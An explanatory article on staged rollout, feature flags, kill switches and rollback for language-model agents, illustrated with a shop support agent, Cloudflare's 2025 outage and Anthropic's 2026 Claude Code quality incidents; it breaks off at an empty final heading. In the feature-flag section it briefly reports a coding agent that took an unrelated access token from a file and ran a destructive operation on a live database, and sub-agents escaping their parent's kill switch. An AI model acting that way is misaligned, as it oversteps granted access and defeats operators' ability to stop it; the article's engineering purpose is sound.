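# Staged rollout, rollback and emergency shutoff for language-model agents

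## What are staged rollout and emergency shutoff, and what do they assume?

In a staged rollout, engineers release a change in a program to a few users first, watch what happens, and extend it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. An emergency shutoff, often called a kill switch, is a control that engineers build in advance to disable part of a running program without releasing a new version. Web companies developed both techniques around 2010, and most large online services now rely on them.

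Many companies have since begun to run language-model agents, programs that can send email or pay out money with little or no human involvement. In the conference talk *Agents Need Feature Flags*, Gupta (2026), a backend engineer, complains that teams release agents much as web teams released websites in 2008, giving every user the new behaviour as soon as someone merges a new prompt. Gupta recommends reusing the web's tools. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, similarly advise online retailers to try prompt changes on a small group of users and keep a switch that turns off a single skill. How well these tools protect users depends on the assumptions behind them.

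### What an agent is

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools and reading the results until a task ends. A tool is any function that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as a database search. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance.

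An online shop might use a customer-support agent that can read orders, edit the notes on a customer's account, send email and issue refunds. The agent can also start a research sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the task, such as searching the shop's policy documents. Anthropic lists order histories, refunds and ticket updates as ordinary parts of a support agent's work, and Shazal and Koen call the research sub-agent a common production pattern.

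Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the stored account notes and the conversation so far into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a reply for the customer or a request for a tool call, in this case to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and sends all of it to the model again, which completes one pass. On the next pass the model may request a £38 refund, and on the one after that it may request a confirming email. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

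Anthropic's developer documentation calls each such pass a turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses the same word for everything from the user's message to the final reply, a span that can include hundreds of tool calls. A promise that a setting will take effect "on the next turn" could therefore refer to the next pass or to the next user message.

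The text only grows during a session, except when it is occasionally summarised to save space, so each pass starts from the text left by earlier passes. The model never accesses the refund system directly. It sends a request to the harness, which can block the request before carrying it out. In Anthropic's toolkit, a developer's code can block a call just before it runs, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of the result. A moment like this, when the program can read its current settings and apply them, is called a decision point.

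An agent's configuration is everything that fixes its behaviour for a run: the prompt, the model, the tools, the memory policy (what the agent may store and reread later) and the autonomy level (how far it may act without a person). Each component has its own version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists similar components and adds the runtime image, the packaged software in which the agent runs. The refund and the email are side effects, changes that the agent's actions make outside its own process, and are in neither list.

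### How software teams limit a bad change

According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, most of the company's incidents begin when engineers push out new software or new settings. The usual defence starts with the feature flag, a setting that the program reads while it runs to determine which behaviour a given user or request gets. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes how programmers leave the old code and the new code side by side on the servers. Where the two paths divide, a small component called the router determines whether the feature is on by checking a table of settings and facts about the request, such as who sent it. Engineers can then change the behaviour by editing the table, without deploying new code to the servers.

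With a flag in place, a team can run a canary release, sending a small share of traffic to the new version and comparing it with the old one before expanding the rollout. In Hodgson's example, the router picks 1% of users by arithmetic on their ID numbers, so each person always lands in the same group, and the team compares that group's revenue and engagement with everyone else's. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests and receives 5% of the traffic, so users see errors on 1% of all requests (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01) instead of the 20% they would see after a full release. A rise of one percentage point can pass for noise on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot each version's error rate separately to see the difference between 20% and almost zero.

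A targeted rollout uses the same router but gives the change to chosen groups, such as staff, beta users or one customer tier. This lets the company decide who bears the risk, though a random sample allows a fairer comparison.

If the new version performs poorly, the team rolls back to the earlier one. *Canary Release* (2014), a short reference article, describes this as simply sending users back to the old version, which has been running all along. It also cautions that each version must be able to read data the other has written to the database.

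An emergency shutoff is often a feature flag left in place. Hodgson's example is a panel of product recommendations that uses a lot of computing power. Operators can switch it off when load is heavy, and the rest of the page still works. One retailer that Hodgson advised disabled many non-critical features this way shortly before a product launch. The switch has to exist beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment that the team is trying to avoid, as paddo (2026) points out in *The Rollback Is the Product*.

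Much of this took shape at a few consumer websites. Flickr's programmers all worked on a single shared copy of the code and sent it to the live site several times a day, so a feature that took months to build had to sit unfinished among working code. Flickr's *Flipping Out* explains how they wrapped such features in flags, with "flippers" to turn them on for individual users. Launching a feature meant changing a single "false" to "true". Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012) describes a Flickr homepage redesign that multiplied database calls roughly tenfold. It launched smoothly because the team had "dark launched" it ten days earlier, which meant the servers did the new work while users still saw the old page. Dark launching did not suit the feature for tagging people in photos, which needed data that did not exist yet. The chat company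 IMVU added automatic rollback when business figures fell significantly, and Facebook made its own employees the first canary. Jez Humble and David Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* described canary releases, which are named after the caged birds that coal miners carried to warn them of gas.

### A setting that went around the gates

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between its customers' websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, much of that network began returning error pages, and the company traced the failure to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025).

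Engineers changed the database permissions at 11:05 UTC. A query that listed traffic traits for a bot-detection model did not specify a database, so under the new permissions it began to return duplicate entries. The query ran every five minutes, and software distributed its output to every machine in the network. The program on those machines had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file past 200 traits, and the program crashed instead of rejecting it. Core traffic was largely back by 14:30 and everything else by 17:06.

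Cloudflare already had staged rollout for software. *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan Cloudflare published a month later, explains that a new software version goes first to employees, then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and reverts automatically if the measurements look wrong. Settings went out by a separate route built for speed, which reached 90% of servers within seconds. A scheduled query produced the file that caused the outage, so no programmer wrote it and no reviewer could have approved it. A second outage on 5 December, which hit 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, also began with a setting that went everywhere at once.

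Engineers were rolling out the permissions change gradually across the database cluster, so for a while the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the cluster it ran on, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The staff suspected an attack. The gradual rollout gave no protection, because each bad file spread instantly, and it made the failure harder to diagnose.

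The outage was not caused by settings alone. paddo compares it with outages at Amazon and Microsoft the month before and observes that each needed both a dormant software defect and a trigger that arrived outside the code pipeline. Code review might have caught the missing size check, but it did not cover the file that triggered the outage.

Engineers restored service with a rollback. They stopped the query's output, put an earlier file into the distribution queue and restarted the affected program. The company's security systems helped slow the recovery by keeping some engineers from the tools they needed. Many customers could not log in to change their own settings because the login page depended on a service that was down. In spring 2026 Cloudflare reported that most of its internal configuration changes now went through gradual rollout with automatic rollback, as its software releases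 already did.

### Four assumptions

Cloudflare's gates depend on every change in behaviour passing through a known control, and they failed because that assumption was false. The standard practices also assume that restoring the old version restores the old behaviour, that harm shows up in the measurements while only a few users have the change, and that stopping the program leaves little to repair. All four assumptions usually hold for a web page, but each is doubtful for an agent.

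A web page's behaviour depends on its code and settings, which the company running it keeps in places it owns. If engineers find a route that has no gate, they can build one, as Cloudflare did. The behaviour of the shop's support agent depends on more things, some of them outside the shop. A manager may reword the prompt in a web form, and the model's supplier may alter the model. Bolin notes that an external tool server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. The agent also edits account notes and reads them in later conversations, so its behaviour towards a customer can change even when nobody at the shop has released anything.

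Rollback works on the web because most page requests start afresh. Google's release principles include reproducible builds, meaning that the same source code yields the same program this week as last. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on updating robot software, describes ordinary rollback as sending traffic back to the old container (a packaged copy of the program), with a trigger measured on stateless requests, which carry nothing over from earlier ones. An agent can carry over a good deal from earlier requests. Suppose a faulty prompt leads the support agent to write in several hundred accounts that the customer has a lifetime discount. The shop restores the old prompt on Tuesday. On Wednesday the restored agent reads those notes and grants the discount, as its old instructions tell it to. Even without such notes, restoring the old prompt may not reproduce the old behaviour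 exactly, because a language model can give different answers to the same text.

A web team can measure a rollout with signals that arrive in seconds. A broken page returns an error code and an overloaded one responds slowly, and Google picks these two signals as the best measures for its example service. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, neither signal appears, because the payment system accepts a valid request and reports success. No one notices the mistake until someone reconciles the accounts or a customer complains. By then the canary may have ended and the change may have reached everyone.

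A canary can do a lot of harm even if it serves few users. An agent could send thousands of emails in a single conversation if nothing limits its use of the email tool. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore lists other ways to limit a canary besides its share of traffic: which tools it may use, how many calls it may make, what data it may reach, how long it may run and how much it may spend. For an agent that only reads and summarises, the paper says that splitting the traffic may be enough.

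Emergency shutoff also assumes that a feature can be stopped cleanly. When operators switch off the recommendations panel, the page has a gap but the shop keeps selling. Websites do write data that outlives a shutdown, but teams usually put kill switches on features that a page can work without. The support agent, however, may halt after it has paid for the kettle but before it has sent the email or updated the account, and the next agent or employee to open the case may pay again. Its research sub-agent also runs its own loop, so halting the support agent doesn't necessarily halt the sub-agent.

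Returning a website to its old version often restores the configuration, undoes earlier actions and stops what is running, all at once. For an agent, these are three separate tasks. Restoring a configuration changes only what later runs will do. Undoing an action means dealing with the refund and the email, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* warns that configuration rollback does not reverse irreversible side effects of this kind. A system whose tools have serious consequences needs separate procedures for compensation, which means further actions that offset the damage without erasing it. Stopping a running agent means ending its current loop and any sub-agents it has started. If the shop puts Monday's prompt back at noon, the morning's mistaken refunds are still paid, and a conversation that opened at 11:58 may still be following the faulty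 prompt.

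## Which parts of an agent can be released separately, and how are the controls built?

A web feature is usually either on or off, so one flag can control it. With an agent, a company may want to change one part at a time. It might give beta users a new prompt while everyone keeps the old model, or withdraw the refund tool and leave the rest of the agent running. Gupta's talk *Agents Need Feature Flags* proposes a design for controlling parts separately. Gupta had promised a live agent on stage in the abstract, but the demonstrations were storyboards, one of them explicitly an illustrative simulation, and Gupta reported no data from a running service. The most useful part of the talk is probably the list of ways such controls break, which Gupta says comes from watching several teams.

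### Six surfaces and their flags

Gupta uses the word "surface" for any part of an agent that changes its behaviour when someone alters it.

| Surface | What the flag sets | Example for the shop's support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which version of the system prompt a group gets | Beta users get a terse new version and everyone else keeps the tested one |
| Tools | Whether the agent may call a given tool for this user | Refunds work for one customer tier only |
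| Models | Which model handles the request | Free-trial users get a cheaper model |
| Memory | How long notes last, who shares them, whether the agent may write them, whether users can see and delete them | Notes expire after 30 days and stay with one customer |
| Autonomy | Whether the agent suggests, acts after confirmation or acts alone | An employee confirms each refund |
| Sub-agents | No flag of their own; they should obey all the others | The research sub-agent loses a tool when the support agent does |

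The sixth flag type is a kill switch, which can disable the whole agent or a single surface. Gupta's name for the middle autonomy setting, "auto-approve", is misleading because a person still has to click to confirm.

These parts change on different schedules. Teams rewrite prompts weekly or daily, often outside the normal deployment process. A new model can differ in what it refuses to do or how much it costs, and the team may take days to notice. Memory changes every time the agent writes a note. If a supplier withdraws a model or has an outage, an operator can use the model flag to send traffic to another model without writing new code, though this helps only if the team has already tried its prompts on the substitute.

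### One refund, step by step

Gupta puts the controls in middleware, a layer of code between the user and the agent's loop. The middleware gets its settings from whatever flag service the company already uses, and the loop itself doesn't change. *Feature Flags for AI Agents*, a guide from FeatBit, which sells a flag service, gives more detail about when to read each flag.

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes in. The middleware collects facts about the request, such as the customer's account tier and region, and looks up the flags that apply. For this customer, the flags turn the agent on, select the tested prompt and the cheaper model, and require an employee to confirm refunds. FeatBit recommends giving every flag a cautious fallback value, such as the last stable prompt or required approval, so that a failed lookup doesn't leave the agent with more freedom than usual.

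Next, the middleware assembles the run using only the chosen prompt, the notes that the memory policy allows and the permitted tools. If a tool is turned off for this customer, the middleware leaves its description out of the model's input, so the model will rarely try to call it.

The model looks up the order and then requests a £38 refund. The middleware reads the refund flag and the autonomy level again just before carrying out the request. If refunds are still on, an employee confirms the request. If an operator has turned them off in the past minute, the middleware rejects the call. In Gupta's storyboard of a similar moment, an agent that has just lost its email tool tells the user it can't send email right now and offers a draft to copy instead.

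The middleware also records the flag values in effect, along with the tool calls and the outcome. An engineer who discovers a wrong refund a week later needs that record to find out which prompt was in use, because the flags may have changed since.

The check before the tool call has to be in code. A prompt can tell the model that refunds need approval, but the model may ignore it, so FeatBit advises enforcing the rule on the server. FeatBit also warns against relying on flags as the only barrier to access. A flag only turns an approved ability on or off, and the agent can still reach anything its credentials allow. Gupta describes an incident in which a coding agent took an unrelated access token from a file and used it for a destructive operation on a live database. A flag on the agent's official database tool would probably not have helped, since the agent reached the database another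 way.

### How installed flags fail

A dashboard can show refunds as off while the agent keeps issuing them. This can happen when the program reads its flags only at the start of a conversation. Suppose a customer starts chatting at 11:50 and an operator turns refunds off at 11:58. At 12:05 the agent issues a refund because it is still using the settings it read at 11:50. Gupta recommends rereading the flags every turn and checking tool permission before execution. The check before execution matters more, because a turn can last long enough for the flags to change partway through.

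AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a hook (developer code that runs at a fixed point) that runs before every model call, so a changed setting can take effect on the next pass of the agent's loop. For changes to the model or the tools, AWS tells developers to build a new agent for each request, so those changes wait until the next request. Even with the hook, the model may request a refund based on text the program assembled just before the operator changed the setting. Checking the setting again at the tool call blocks that refund.

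If an agent rereads every flag on every pass, however, a conversation could begin under one prompt and end under another, and the team could not attribute its outcome to either. It seems better to keep the same prompt and model throughout a task and reread only the off switches before each call. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* reports that Anthropic did something similar when it updated its Claude Research system. The company kept the old and new versions running together and shifted traffic gradually, so that agents in the middle of a task could finish it.

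Gupta considers sub-agents that bypass the middleware the biggest failure. The support agent may follow every flag and then start a research sub-agent that calls the model and the tools directly. None of the support agent's controls, including the kill switch, then apply to the sub-agent. The fix is to build the middleware into the code that starts sub-agents as well as the entry point for users.

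*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that lets a sub-agent do only what every member of the chain above it may also do. If the support agent can read orders, search policies and issue refunds, and the shop allows the sub-agent to read orders and search policies, the sub-agent can do both. If the support agent then loses access to orders, the sub-agent loses it too, provided that the system recalculates the permissions they share at each check. Tallam tested the rule in the core of a policy engine, where it held on every trial, but has not yet tested it with a live agent.

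Facts about the user can also go out of date. A customer on the paid tier at the start of a long conversation may have cancelled by the twentieth message. The agent still follows the paid-tier prompt, and the team counts the conversation in the wrong group when it compares versions. Gupta recommends logging the user's segment with each conversation, which helps the team reconstruct what happened but doesn't correct the targeting. If a tool depends on the customer's tier, the middleware should look up the tier again before calling it.

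Some companies send their model requests through a gateway that stores replies and reuses them to save money. After an operator uses a flag to withdraw a prompt, the gateway may keep returning replies that the old prompt produced, even if the flag works correctly. One way to prevent this is to include the configuration's version in the key for each stored reply, so that requests made under the new version never match old replies.

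Gupta's remaining fault concerns people. A kill switch fires, nobody gets an alert, and the product's owner finds out the following week.

### What to build first

Gupta would start with one kill switch for the whole agent and one for each tool, then put a flag check in front of every tool call. The next step is to increase autonomy gradually. The agent can only suggest each action at first, then can take it with confirmation as the team gains trust, and the team grants permission to act alone one tool at a time. After that, the team moves the prompt out of the code and into settings that a flag can select. The last step is to monitor figures such as how often the kill switch fires and how a canary's error rate compares with the old version's, although Gupta wants teams to collect these from the first day.

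This order gives operators a way to stop the agent before it gives them new ways to vary it. Human confirmation of the riskier actions is also in place before the team starts experimenting with prompts.

The first two steps are hard to separate in practice, because a switch for a single tool has no effect unless code checks it before the call. The order also omits model routing and memory, though both are among the six flag types. For the support agent, memory controls should probably come early, because false notes stay in memory after the prompt that caused them is removed.

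### Why separate flags multiply

Suppose the shop adopts the whole scheme, with 3 prompts, 2 models, 2 memory policies, 3 autonomy levels and an on-off flag for each of 4 tools (reading orders, editing notes, sending email and issuing refunds). The number of possible configurations is

3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2⁴ = 576.

The tools account for a factor of 16, and a fifth tool would double the total to 1,152. The total assumes only two memory policies. Gupta's memory settings offer three choices of retention, three of scope and two each for writing and visibility, and these 36 policies would raise the total to 10,368. Some configurations are duplicates. If the autonomy level governs only actions that change something, it has no effect when notes, email and refunds are all off, so only 528 of the 576 configurations are distinct.

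Settings that work separately can fail together. For example, if a new prompt tells the agent to end every conversation by promising an email summary, but the email tool is off, customers will wait for a message that never arrives. Gupta advises testing every combination of settings (the Cartesian product). Running 50 test conversations on each of 576 configurations would take 28,800 conversations, before any repeats to allow for variation in the model's answers.

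Testers of ordinary software often settle for pairwise testing, choosing configurations so that every pair of settings appears in at least one. About a dozen configurations cover all the pairs here. Testing them would catch the missing email summary, because it depends on one prompt and one tool, but might miss a fault that requires a particular combination of prompt, model and memory policy.

Most of the 576 combinations never occur in normal operation. An untested one is most likely to appear during an incident, when an operator switches off a tool and moves traffic to the fallback model while a canary of a new prompt is still running.

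Old flags add to the total. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites earlier research that found about a quarter of the flags in open-source projects last more than eight years. Engineers often put off removing them. The delivery company DoorDash, whose experience the paper describes, built a group of language-model agents to remove old flags. Gupta wants every flag to have an owner and a removal date, but FeatBit makes an exception for permanent controls such as kill switches and approval rules, which it says should be documented and kept.

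### Releasing one versioned bundle

A team can avoid most of these combinations by releasing the settings together. AWS's *Configuration bundles* describes a bundle as an unchangeable snapshot of an agent's prompt, model ID, tool descriptions and any other settings it reads while running. Every edit creates a new version with its own ID and a link to the previous version. AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles* explains how to compare two versions on live traffic. A gateway tags each request with a reference to one version, and the agent loads that version's settings, so a single deployed program can serve both test groups. The team can therefore test all the settings in a new version together and restore the previous ones in one step.

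LinkedIn uses this approach for a customer-support agent much like the shop's. Its engineers release versioned prompts and retrieval settings (which control what the agent searches) after offline tests and a staged rollout, and can return to the previous version if the measurements get worse. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026), each improvement cycle takes hours to days. LinkedIn also releases the agent's longer-lived knowledge in versions, which would give the shop a known state to return to after a bad batch of notes. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents that extends the idea to passwords, storage and tool servers. Engineers declare all of them in one definition that they can review like code.

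Bundles make it harder to isolate the effect of a single change. If version 12 changes both the prompt and the model and wrong refunds increase, the team can't tell which change caused the increase, and returning to version 11 discards any improvement along with the fault. Customer groups that need different settings need different bundles, and the team has to make each correction in every bundle. Bundles also make it slower to turn off one tool in an emergency, because the team has to create and release a new version first.

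A company that switches to a different agent framework also has to translate its bundles. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) compares popular frameworks and finds no common way to represent a configuration. For example, one framework describes "crews" and tasks, and another describes agents that hand work to one another.

The shop could combine the two methods by putting the prompt, model, memory policy and autonomy level in one bundle and keeping separate switches only for turning tools off. With two bundles live during a canary and four tool switches, there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 configurations, few enough to test them all.

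### Recording what a version may do

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, the November 2026 survey of 355 papers, describes four strands of research on agent versions, including build identification and distribution. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, fingerprints the files that go into a runtime image to determine when to rebuild it. Cerebrum packages agents for distribution with their dependencies and version history. Its integrity checks confirm which agent a user received, but Cerebrum has no formal process for vetting uploaded agents, so the checks don't show that an agent behaves well.

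Authority-change review checks whether a new version lets the agent do more than the old one. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose a structured record of an agent's tools, permissions, memory, credentials, autonomy level and approval rules, which a program can compare between versions. They wrote such records for 13 open-source agents and made 33 alterations, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. The program found and correctly classified all 33, which was close to guaranteed because the alterations were to the fields it compares. Keeping the record accurate is harder in practice, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that incomplete records can hide risk. If the refund tool gains the power to close accounts and nobody updates its entry, the comparison will miss the change. The survey adds that a comparison of this kind informs a reviewer but doesn't itself block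 a release.

The survey's fullest example of evaluation-guided rollout is Nubank, a digital bank. Nubank uses versioned prompts, offline tests and gradual release for its customer-support agents, and transfers the customer to a human when the agent's confidence is low. Five deployments are evidence that this process works in daily use, but the effect of the transfer rule alone has not been measured. The researcher Ponduru recommends a longer sequence of replayed cases, a sandbox, a canary and then independent review. This sequence had not been evaluated when the survey appeared.

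### Tools that an outside provider can change

A company's own bundle cannot keep a tool's behaviour from changing if another company runs the tool. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server sends the agent's program a list of tools with descriptions, which the program adds to the model's input. The server then carries out the model's tool calls. If the provider rewrites a description, it in effect edits the shop's prompt. If it changes only the code behind the tool, the prompt stays the same but the results differ.

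How often this happens depends on what is counted. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the public MCP registry, where providers list their servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one such change while keeping the same identifiers. Kraishan also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host, and believes most of these were routine migrations. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found less change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed, and the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes.

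The two sets of figures are compatible, because Kraishan excluded servers with only one published version and counted changes over up to eleven months. Both studies measured the short entry that describes a server as a whole. The registry holds no definitions of individual tools, so neither study could track the descriptions that models read or what the tools did.

A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets a server state how long its list of tools should be considered fresh. The protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this period a hint, not a guarantee. The server may change its tools before the period ends, and unless it sends a notice, an agent with a five-minute-old list may be working from outdated descriptions.

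The shop has more control if it pins versions, which means recording the exact version of a tool server's software, running its own copy, and upgrading only through its own staged rollout. For servers the provider runs, Kraishan recommends storing the host address on first use and alerting the user if it changes. Bharti advises companies that audit the registry to recheck a description as soon as its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) changes. The shop could do the same with the tool descriptions its agent receives, and hold back any edited description until it has been through a canary.

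The most obvious limit of pinning is that the shop can't make a provider keep an old version running. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks.

Even a pinned copy can change its answers. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 servers at fixed versions and sent the same requests to 59 of their tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently. Three reported the weather, so their answers were expected to change. A fourth recommended documentation pages, and its answers drifted until they reached the maximum distance on the researchers' scale, apparently because the online service behind it changed. The other three changed after the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same recorded versions. Those servers relied on an unpinned library, and the newly installed copy worded its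 error messages differently. Seven in 59 is a poor estimate of how often tools develop problems, but the results show that a pin needs to cover both the tool and the libraries it relies on.

Chen and colleagues propose testing behaviour directly. They record a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs, send some of those inputs again before the agent uses the tool, and refuse the tool if the answers differ too much. In a test, they secretly replaced tools with altered copies and gave an agent 16 tasks. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The benchmark marked every task as a success in both cases, so a team that watched only the success rate would have missed the substitution. The check missed two altered tools because none of the test inputs used the part that had changed.

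The shop could easily run such a test on the tool that reads orders, but testing the one that issues refunds would be harder because a test refund pays out real money. Chen and colleagues test state-changing tools in a sandbox that they reset each time. If there is no sandbox, they advise against giving a verdict on the tool.

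## What happened when faulty changes to prompts, settings and models reached users?

Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have published accounts of changes that made their language models behave worse for the public. Anthropic's account concerns Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, and covers a setting, a bug in the harness and a line in the prompt. The other two incidents date from 2025 and involve chatbots, which mostly answer people instead of acting for them. xAI's fault was in the instructions and OpenAI's was in the model, and agents have both of these parts too. Each account comes from the company that made the mistake, and outsiders can check only some of the details.

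### Claude Code's lower default effort

In February 2026 Anthropic released its model Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with a setting called "effort" on high by default. Effort affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). On high, the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen appeared to freeze, and it used up some customers' allowances quickly. Anthropic changed the default to medium on 4 March, according to its 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

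Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, it had found in internal tests that medium effort produced slightly worse work and much shorter waits on most tasks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News as bcherny that a dialog had announced the new default and let people opt out. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored high as the default.

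A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have ended the episode any sooner. Anthropic heard the complaints early and spent about a month trying to make the setting more visible before abandoning the new default. A canary judged on the usual web measurements would have looked like a success, because answers arrived faster and cost less. The company needed to know which default people preferred after working with both. A trial of high effort as the default for business customers might have shown this, but Cherny announced it only after the complaints had come in.

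### Sessions that lost their reasoning

The second fault came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume idle sessions. Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy of each conversation, called a cache, so that the model doesn't have to repeat the work each time it runs. If the user is away long enough, the copy expires and the model must process the whole conversation again at the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes Cherny's extreme example of a session with 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. After an hour's break, a single message in that session could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

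On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to shorten the text by removing the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Reasoning is the text a model writes while it works out what to do, and the harness normally keeps it so that later passes include the reasons for earlier edits. Because of a bug, the harness instead removed reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the harness removed even the current turn's reasoning.

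If Claude had decided to leave a file alone because another program depended on it, that reason would be gone from the text a few turns later, and Claude might edit the file. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Some also found their allowances running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the text kept being shortened and no longer matched the stored copy, so the model had to process it again each time.

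The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the faulty change.

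Anthropic describes sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case. In a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated spending more time prompting in them than in new ones. One enthusiast is a poor sample of Anthropic's customers, but people who rely on an agent all day probably leave more sessions open than occasional users do.

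A canary would have had a good chance of catching this bug, because cache misses are unambiguous and a program can count them within minutes. If Anthropic had given the change to a small share of customers and compared their resumed sessions with everyone else's, it would have seen the new version miss the cache on turn after turn. The engineers would have had to look at resumed sessions separately, though, because the many short sessions would otherwise have hidden much of the difference.

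### A length limit in the prompt

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and scored the results on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limit on 20 April, after four days. Anthropic had written the limit for Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

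Wider testing before release would probably have helped more here than a slower rollout. A 3% drop is hard to detect in live traffic because tasks differ and a model's performance varies even on the same task, so a canary would have needed many runs. The limit was also released on the same day as a new model, and a canary that included both could not have separated their effects. The ablation separated them without exposing customers to the fault.

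InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found length instructions still in the prompt after the announced removal. This is weaker evidence than the independent confirmation InfoQ takes it to be. The phrase the user quotes, "short and concise", is not the 25-word limit, so Anthropic may have removed one instruction and left an older one. The user also got better output from a hook that reminded the model of several things at once, so the improvement doesn't show which reminder helped.

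### Why three faults looked like general decline

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and explained them seven weeks later. At first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor its standard tests reproduced the problems.

| Dates in 2026 | Faults in the current version | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort | People who had never chosen an effort level |
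| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort and lost reasoning | The same people, and anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning | Anyone who resumed an idle session |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three | People who had not yet installed the fix |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit | Users of all three affected models |

A programmer who had manually set effort to high would have seen no change on 4 March, because Claude Code remembers a chosen setting. But if they left sessions open overnight, Claude would have started forgetting things at the end of the month. A colleague who kept the default and finished every job in one sitting would have seen the work get worse on 4 March and better on 7 April, and would never have encountered the forgetting bug. Their reports would have no starting date or symptom in common. Across thousands of users, complaints like these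 make the model seem to be getting worse in some general way.

Adding the reports together also makes each fault look smaller. Suppose one session in ten resumes after a long break, and the bug raises the share of failed tasks in those sessions from 10% to 20%. The failure rate for the whole service then rises only from 10% to 11% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%), even though the fault is serious for someone with many idle sessions.

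Anthropic had announced only one of the changes, and that one then drew attention away from the others. On 14 April Fortune (2026) reported accusations that Anthropic had not been candid. Some users told the magazine that they felt "gaslit". The company declined to answer Fortune's specific questions on the record, and Cherny's public reply to users was about effort. Two days later, Anthropic again acknowledged the effort change in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) and denied that a shortage of computing power had caused it. By then it had restored high effort and fixed the reasoning bug.

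One user, Stella Laurenzo, had published an audit, summarised by InfoQ, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. The effort setting could explain this, because it partly controls how many files the model reads, but so could the loss of the model's notes on what it had already learned. The audit could not separate these causes, and the postmortem does not confirm all of its claims, but during a rollout a company could track how many files each version reads before each edit.

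Anthropic learned of the first two faults from complaints, which depend on someone watching the agent work. One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality and corrects it, but in an automated pipeline the damage may not appear until three tasks later. Other users said that Claude Code sometimes passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this was visible only in a detailed log. The postmortem does not discuss this.

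### What Anthropic promised and what it has done since

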